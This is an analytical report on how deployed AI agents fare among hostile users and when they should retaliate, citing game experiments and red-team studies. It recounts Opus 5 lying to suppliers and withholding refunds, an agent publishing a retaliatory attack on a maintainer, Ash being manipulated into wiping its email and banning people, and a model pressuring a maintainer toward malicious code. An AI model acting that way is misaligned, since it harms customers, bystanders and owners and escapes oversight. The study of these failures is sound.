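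Results for Anthropic's models after Opus 4.8 are mixed. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as its most aligned model on an automated audit, in which other models tested it in a wide range of simulated situations. Opus 5 also resisted prompt injection better than Opus 4.8 did. However, Andon Labs found that it lied to suppliers and withheld refunds. Both findings can be correct, because an audit that averages over many kinds of situations may give little weight to a long contest for money in which each small deception is profitable. The system card for Opus 5, unlike the one for Opus 4.8, has no section on Vending-Bench.

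If Opus 5 came out of the new business training, that training has restored the skill without removing the dishonesty. The final balance would not reveal this, because it rises by the same amount whether the model avoids losing a dollar to a fraudulent wholesaler or withholds a dollar it owes a customer. Andon Labs could report money lost to dishonest parties separately from money taken from honest ones. Training that improved only a model's defences would reduce the first amount without increasing the second.

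## Deploying adaptive agents among hostile people and machines

Agents that run shops or handle email also deal with people, and some people treat a machine worse than another person. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, measured this in nine online experiments with almost 2,000 participants, who knew whether they were playing a person or an AI agent. In the Trust game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or leave the decision to the second player. The second player could then give both of them 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing.

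The AI agents cooperated as often as people had in the same role. The table gives the share of participants who cooperated in the games, which they played only once each.

| Game | With a person | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Reciprocity, last decision | 43% | 22% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% |

Mistrust can't explain the gap in the Trust game, because second players already knew that their partner had trusted them. In the Reciprocity game, the co-player risked its own payoff purely to benefit the participant, yet most participants kept everything when the co-player was an AI agent. They also felt less guilty about it. People exploited the machines for profit rather than to beat them, since the gap was small enough to be due to chance in the stag hunt, where nobody gains by letting down a cooperative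 partner.

In a replication, the researchers told half the participants that the agent earned money for an institution, and people still exploited it in the Trust game. Without that information, an exploiter could reasonably think that a program loses nothing when it loses points. The experiments did not test whether people would exploit an agent when a particular person bears the loss, as the owner of a shopping agent would.

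The size of the effect depends on where people live. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan. In the Trust game, 56% of second players cooperated with AI agents and 66% with people, a difference that could be due to chance. On a guilt scale from 0 to 6, people who had exploited an AI agent averaged 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States.

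People can still treat a machine partner worse than a human one when the machine is a language model. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports that in all five of its games, people made choices that lowered payoffs when they faced an AI partner. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, had 1,152 people play prisoner's dilemmas after exchanging messages with their partners, who changed every round. People cooperated with "fair" agents, which put their own interests slightly first, about as often as with other people. They cooperated less with selfish agents and with agents that always cooperated, and they broke more promises to the always-cooperating agents than to the fair ones.

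People behaved better in longer relationships. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had participants play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, mostly against GPT-5.2. People cooperated with the model in 49% of rounds without communication and in 84% with a chat before each game. When they could chat before every round, they cooperated at least as much with the model as with another person. The model mostly played tit for tat, so a person who defected could expect it to defect in return.

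### Cautious cars and a chatbot that copied its users

A pedestrian and a self-driving car play a version of Chicken. Pedestrians hesitate to step in front of a human driver, who might be distracted or angry, but they can step in front of a car that always brakes without risk. Adam Millard-Ball, who studies transport planning, argued in 2018 that pedestrians would therefore be able to cross freely in front of self-driving cars, which would slow the cars down in cities. Drivers may also take advantage of them. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that human drivers deny self-driving cars the right of way at junctions more often than they deny it to each other. In LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, Ophelia Deroy, the senior author of the 2021 experiments, warns that self-driving cars will cause traffic jams if nobody lets them join the traffic.

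A self-driving car can't defend itself by threatening to hit people. It needs outside protection, such as traffic laws and cameras that record offenders.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay was vulnerable in a different way because it learned from anyone who talked to it. After Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016, users worked together to feed it racist and sexist material. Tay began to post similar messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day of its release. Some of the worst posts came from a feature that made Tay repeat a user's words, so learning was only part of the cause. Tay insulted uninvolved groups of people rather than retaliating against the users who manipulated it.

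### Two weeks of attacks

In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues exposed more capable agents to hostile users in *Agents of Chaos*. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that ran on Claude Opus or Kimi K2.5. Each agent had an owner, an email account, memory files and control of its own virtual machine. The researchers looked for ways the agents could fail and did not measure how often they did.

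An agent called Ash named six researchers in a public post without asking them. One of them complained, dismissed each remedy Ash offered and demanded a bigger one. Ash deleted the names from its memory files, showed what it had removed and finally agreed to leave the server. It announced more than a dozen times that it would stop responding, but it had no way to ignore messages, so it kept answering. It changed course only when its owner told it to remove anyone who wanted it gone.

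On another occasion, a researcher who did not own Ash asked it to keep a password secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email. After the researcher approved what Ash called a "nuclear" option, it wiped its local email setup. Its owner had to reinstall the setup, and the email remained on the provider's server.

None of the 16 cases describes an agent retaliating on its own initiative against someone mistreating it. Ash gave in far too easily, though it and the other agents also refused many attacks. But attackers could turn an agent against other people. One researcher persuaded Ash to follow a "constitution" that the researcher could edit, then added a list of banned members, and Ash removed people from the server. Another posed as Ash's owner and invented a dangerous enemy, and Ash sent a warning to its whole mailing list. If an agent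 is willing to punish wrongdoers, anyone who makes a convincing false accusation can use it to harm innocent people.

### The rejected contribution

The same month, an agent did attack a person who had obstructed it. The target, Scott Shambaugh, gives his account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. He is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, and he rejected a code change proposed by an agent called MJ Rathbun. The project required human involvement in new contributions and, as Shambaugh explains, had set this task aside for beginners. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published an attack on him of about 1,100 words. Willison (2026), a programmer writing the same week, also reports that the agent replied to the rejection with a link to the post.

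It is uncertain how far the agent acted alone. Shambaugh's analysis shows that it worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that period. The operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted autonomously, a 20% chance that the operator directed the attack and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent.

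The agent's instruction file included the line "Don't stand down" and an instruction not to let humans or AI bully it. The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when that line had appeared, so a person may have written it or the agent may have added it after some earlier experience. In either case, the agent retaliated against Shambaugh for turning down a contribution, which was not an attack.

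Agents may also pressure people simply to finish a task. Anderson recounts that in August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5, during cybersecurity testing, tried to pressure an open-source maintainer into accepting malicious code.

### Whether to keep learning after release

If developers freeze an agent's weights at release, users can't retrain it. Freezing the weights would have protected the copy of Gemma that another copy trained to accept almost nothing. But opponents can plan against an agent whose behavior doesn't change, as researchers did when they exploited pricing algorithms with a planned series of price changes.

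An agent with frozen weights can also learn in other ways. Ash adopted the hostile constitution through its memory files, and MJ Rathbun may have acquired its combative instructions similarly. But an agent without memory is no safer. Ash had caught a researcher impersonating its owner, but when the researcher tried again in a new private channel, Ash had no record of the first attempt. It accepted the false identity and deleted its own memory files.

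Developers could let an agent remember how particular partners have behaved but keep its rules in a file that neither the agent nor its users can edit. They could also review records of attacks before using them in training. The agent would then adapt more slowly, and a new fraud may keep working until the next update.

### Which co-players to train against

An agent trained only with cooperative partners has no incentive to learn to defend itself, while one trained only with cheats may learn to treat everybody as a cheat. The training pool should therefore resemble the population the agent will meet, including its honest majority. The experiments in Japan and the United States suggest that this population varies by country, so a pool based on American behaviour could make an agent too suspicious elsewhere.

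Suspicion can also make agents ignore useful information. In one of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, while facts that only individual agents knew favoured the better one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Training agents to distrust what others tell them could make this problem worse.

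Anderson adds that pressure to resist exploitation may tie agents more closely to their current goals and make them harder to correct. It may also lead to dishonesty, as it did with Opus 4.7. Cooperative training carries the opposite risk of collusion. A varied pool helps only if training also penalises agents for cheating honest partners and refusing legitimate correction.

### Withdrawing or asking a human

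An agent that misjudges someone does less harm by withdrawing than by retaliating. Suppose 2% of the people who contact an agent intend to cheat it, and it detects 90% of them but wrongly suspects 5% of the honest people. Among 1,000 people, it will suspect 18 cheats and 49 honest people. If it retaliates against everyone it suspects, 49 of the 67 people it harms will be honest. If it ends the conversation instead, those 49 lose a transaction and perhaps some time.

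Some models can already withdraw. In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end persistently abusive conversations in its chat app as a last resort, mainly out of concern for the models' possible welfare. The feature could have spared Ash its long argument with the researcher. But it deters very little, because the user can immediately start a new conversation.

Withdrawal can also hurt other users. After Ash agreed to leave the server, it refused to respond to people who had taken no part in the dispute, so one person had effectively cut off the service for everyone. An agent should be able to stop dealing with one person without abandoning the rest. Some agents, such as a car in the middle of a junction, can't safely leave and need a safe way to yield instead.

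Asking a human for help works only if somebody answers. When the agent MJ Rathbun asked its operator about other people's comments, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". An agent must also be able to check who is answering. When a researcher claimed that an impostor had taken over an owner's accounts, two agents checked by asking the owner's chat account. They correctly concluded that there had been no takeover, but an impostor would have controlled that account too, so their check could not have detected a real one.

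### Limits on severity and duration

An agent can retaliate mildly and still deter cheating. In the game that Anwar and Georgalos used, a player earned 30 points a round when both cooperated, 17 when both defected, and 37 for exploiting a cooperator. A game lasted five rounds on average, so cooperating throughout earned about 150 points. Suppose an agent answered only half of all defections, each with a single round of defection. A constant defector would then earn 37 points in the first round and an average of 27 in each later one, for a total of 145. Cheating once and then cooperating would also score lower than cooperating throughout, since it gains 7 points and loses 12 on average.

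GPT-5.2 punished for longer than people did in these games. Longer punishments do more damage if the agent has misunderstood what happened. A safer rule would direct the response only at the offender, keep it no more severe than the offence, and end it when the offence ends. It would also bar the agent from introducing new kinds of harm. Under this rule, an agent whose code a maintainer has rejected could ask for the reasons or take its work elsewhere, but not attack the maintainer's reputation.

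Mild responses cannot deter every offence. Suppose a seller overcharges an agent by $100, and the agent catches half of such attempts and recovers the money. The seller still gains an average of $50 per attempt. Overcharging would become unprofitable only if the seller paid a fine of more than $100 each time it was caught, on top of the refund. But letting the agent impose such fines itself would make its mistakes more harmful. A court or a trading platform is better placed to impose them, because it can hear both sides first.

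### A channel for explanations

Some conflicts end once each side knows what the other wants. The agents on Anthropic's shared server had to learn what the others wanted through notes in files. In the games against GPT-5.2, one conversation beforehand was enough, and letting people chat before every round raised cooperation by less than one percentage point more. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that further talk added little because the model began by cooperating and rarely defected first.

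Agreements alone offer less protection. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, people often promised to cooperate and then defected. Partners changed every round, so a betrayed agent could not respond in a later one.

Manipulators can also use a channel for explanations. Ash's accuser did all the damage through conversation. Shapira and colleagues point out that language models read instructions and data in the same form, so a model can't reliably tell an explanation from a command. The agent should therefore require confirmation from outside the conversation before it does anything drastic, such as deleting files or removing people.

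### Tests before release

Developers could check these choices with scripted partners, including some that deserve no response. The table lists suggested tests based on the failures described above.

| Scripted partner | What the agent should do | What failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats whatever the agent does | Stop dealing with it | The agent pays for useless punishment or keeps giving |
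| Cheats only if nobody responds | Withhold cooperation promptly | The agent invites exploitation |
| Does harm once by mistake, then explains | Check the explanation and continue | The agent starts feuds |
| Cheats for a while, then reforms | Resume cooperation, starting with small stakes | The agent holds grudges |
| Politely refuses a request | Accept the refusal or appeal | The agent treats obstacles as attacks |
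| Falsely accuses someone else | Look for independent evidence | Attackers can direct the agent at others |
| Demands more after every concession | Offer a fair remedy and then stop | Pressure overrides the agent's judgement |

The tests should also include partners that have not yet done anything. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) studied language models in a four-player public goods game with punishment. The agents that punished contributors did so from the start, not in response to earlier events. How much an agent was punished in one round was also almost unrelated to how much it punished in the next. Counting punishments alone would make such agents look vengeful when they were not responding to anyone.

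Passing a fixed set of tests is weak evidence that an agent can withstand determined attackers. Several researchers failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one succeeded by opening a new channel. An agent that passes 100 independent trials could still fail about 3% of the time, and attackers will look for those cases. Developers therefore also need testers who change tactics after each failed attack.

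### The case for some retaliation

People can exploit an agent without risk if they know it never responds to mistreatment. Karpus and colleagues warn that people may exploit AI more if companies and legislators announce that it will always be benevolent. The way people treated always-cooperative agents in Wang and colleagues' experiments supports this warning. GPT-5.2, which did retaliate, got good cooperation from people who could talk to it.

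However, neither experiment isolates the effect of retaliation. The fair agents did well even though they never met the same person twice and so could not retaliate. GPT-5.2 played tit for tat with everyone, so there was no forgiving version to compare it with. A better experiment would use one model with the same chat in every game and vary only whether it responds to defection.

The evidence also supports only mild retaliation. Tit for tat withholds cooperation from the offender, as a business does when it stops serving a customer who doesn't pay. The evidence doesn't support publishing attacks on people or disabling their accounts.

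Institutions can deter cheats in ways that individual agents cannot. A platform can suspend a cheat's account, a payment company can reverse a transfer, and a court can award damages, even when the agent and the cheat will never meet again. In the simulations of honour cultures, agents that always fought back became rare when the police were reliable. Dependable protection could similarly reduce deployed agents' need to defend themselves.

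Such protection is still patchy. Anthropic notes that agents currently have no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to. Reputation systems can also spread false accusations. After Ash wiped its email setup, another agent put Ash on an "arrests" list for stealing the researcher's password, although the researcher had given it the password and asked it to delete the email.

Penalties may also fail to change how agents behave. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a punishment option raised people's final-round contributions by about 12 of their 20 tokens but lowered language models' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Penalties are more likely to work on the agents' operators, who can change an agent's instructions or switch it off.

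### Who pays when an agent is wrong

When an agent retaliates against the wrong person, that person is the first to be harmed. Shambaugh spent hours writing a public reply, and about a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw sided with the agent. The operator stayed anonymous and kept the agent running for six days after the attack. When Ash wiped its email setup to please a stranger, its owner had to repair it.

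Shapira and colleagues leave open who should be responsible in such cases. Their candidates include the person who made the request, the owner, the developers of the agent software and the company that supplied the model. Shambaugh argues that operators should be liable, and that rules should make AI agents identifiable and traceable to their owners and require platforms to enforce this.

It is sensible to start by holding operators liable, because they write an agent's instructions and decide how closely to supervise it. An operator who expected to pay for the damage would have had good reason to read the post about Shambaugh before it appeared. But making the operator bear the whole loss would be unfair if somebody else had tricked the agent, as the researcher with the false constitution did, or if a defect in the model had caused the attack. In those cases the operator could recover some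 of the money from whoever was at fault, and the injured person would not have to work out who that was. Someone would still have to identify the operator, which Shambaugh was unable to do.
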